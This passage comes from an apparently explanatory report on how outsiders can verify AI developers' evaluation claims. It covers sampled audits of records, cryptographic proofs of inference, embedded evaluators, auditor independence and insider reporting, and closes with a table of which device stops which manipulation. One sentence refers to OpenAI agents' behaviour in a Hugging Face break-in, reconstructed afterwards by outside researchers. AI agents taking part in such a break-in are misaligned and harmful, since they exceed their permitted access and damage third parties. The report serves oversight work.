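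The calculation depends on two conditions. First, the developer must commit to all the records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, and must have no influence over the choice. If it could keep redrawing the sample, it would have about an even chance of getting one with no altered records within 15 tries. Song's system chooses its sample by a formula that a dishonest developer could rerun with slightly different data, so it has to take far more samples than the simple calculation suggests. Second, the auditor must be able to recognise an altered record. Anyone can regrade an answer, but the auditor needs a rerun or a proof to confirm that the model wrote it.

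Random checks can also make proofs much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a company commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and then opens randomly chosen parts. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, a sample gives weaker evidence than a full proof. With Song's default settings, for example, a company could fake just under half of the calculations without failing the check.

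### When is an outside evaluator independent?

An expert has to judge whether a test was worth running and whether the testers tried hard enough, because cryptography can't establish either. That judgment often relies on material the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency will never be enough, because many important details are confidential and should remain so. It proposes something like financial auditing, in which outsiders inspect private records and publish their conclusions.

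In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for this in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to:

- be independent of the companies, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings
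- come from several organisations with different expertise, and be free to say where they disagree
- publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions
- have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations with employees.

Most of these conditions concern what happens when the findings are unwelcome. That is the right emphasis, because a company has little reason to interfere with an evaluator that agrees with it. None of 12 developers promises in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

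Evaluators' access also has to produce evidence that readers can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Readers learn most when evaluators name a claim, explain how they tried to disprove it and say what they couldn't check.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the outcome publicly. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators state in their reports which claim they tested and what evidence shows the result is valid. The same format would suit a claim that a model lacks a particular ability, since it gives the evaluator a specific claim to try to disprove.

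Evaluators still need the developer to give them access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security and can choose which staff Apollo meets, and that Transluce may see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the companies' announcements.

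Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive. OpenAI did this voluntarily, and Mowshowitz considers the four partners credible. But he agrees that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Limits of this kind can determine what an investigation finds. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what its agents had done. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which was arguably what other developers most needed to know.

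The hope of being invited back may influence evaluators even if nobody threatens them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard for evaluators, can't deal with this. He adds that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at the company also has a reason to be lenient.

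A more familiar problem is that auditors may be lenient toward companies that pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Preventing the company that pays from choosing the auditor seems the most important step, because an auditor has much less reason to please a client that can't replace it.

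Laws that require outside checks would make evaluators less dependent on invitations from developers, and Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. But a company that still chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. NPR reports that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they evaluate.

### What insiders can reveal

Employees are sometimes the only people who know a test took place. They can tell an evaluator that the team ran a benchmark six times, or that someone lowered the token budget just before a weapons test. No registry, log or proof can supply this if the developer never recorded it.

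A result known to several employees is risky to hide, even if each of them is unlikely to reveal it. If ten employees know and each has a 5% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to just under 10%.

A dispute at OpenAI matters even to people who only want to know whether its scores are right. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried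 that the company would search their phones.

OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. Whoever is right, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, many will say as little as possible.

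Developers could reduce this uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission. The list could include the number of runs, abandoned tests, changes to the plan and disagreements about the conclusions. The evaluator could then report whether staff had felt free to answer.

### What each device stops

| Device | Manipulation it stops | What still gets through |
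|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Changing outcomes, exclusions or thresholds after seeing the results, if someone compares the two | Tests run before registration or never registered |
| Cryptographic commitment and append-only log | Backdating a plan, or secretly editing questions and records | False entries, and tests never entered |
| Attested run in an enclave | Reporting a score the model didn't get, or releasing a different version unnoticed | The best of several runs, weak elicitation, compromised chips |
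| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without trust in a chip manufacturer | The best of several runs, weak elicitation, faked tool results |
| Outside rerun | Large exaggerations | Small exaggerations, and claims about models outsiders can't use |
| Test set held by others | Training on the questions or tuning the model to them | Faulty questions, and leaks once testing begins |
| Random checks of records | Altering more than a few per cent of the results | Smaller alterations, and tests without records |
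| Embedded evaluators | Weak elicitation and selective reporting, if they have enough access and can publish | Whatever the developer withholds or redacts |
| Insiders | Hiding a test from everyone outside | Whatever employees don't know or are afraid to say |
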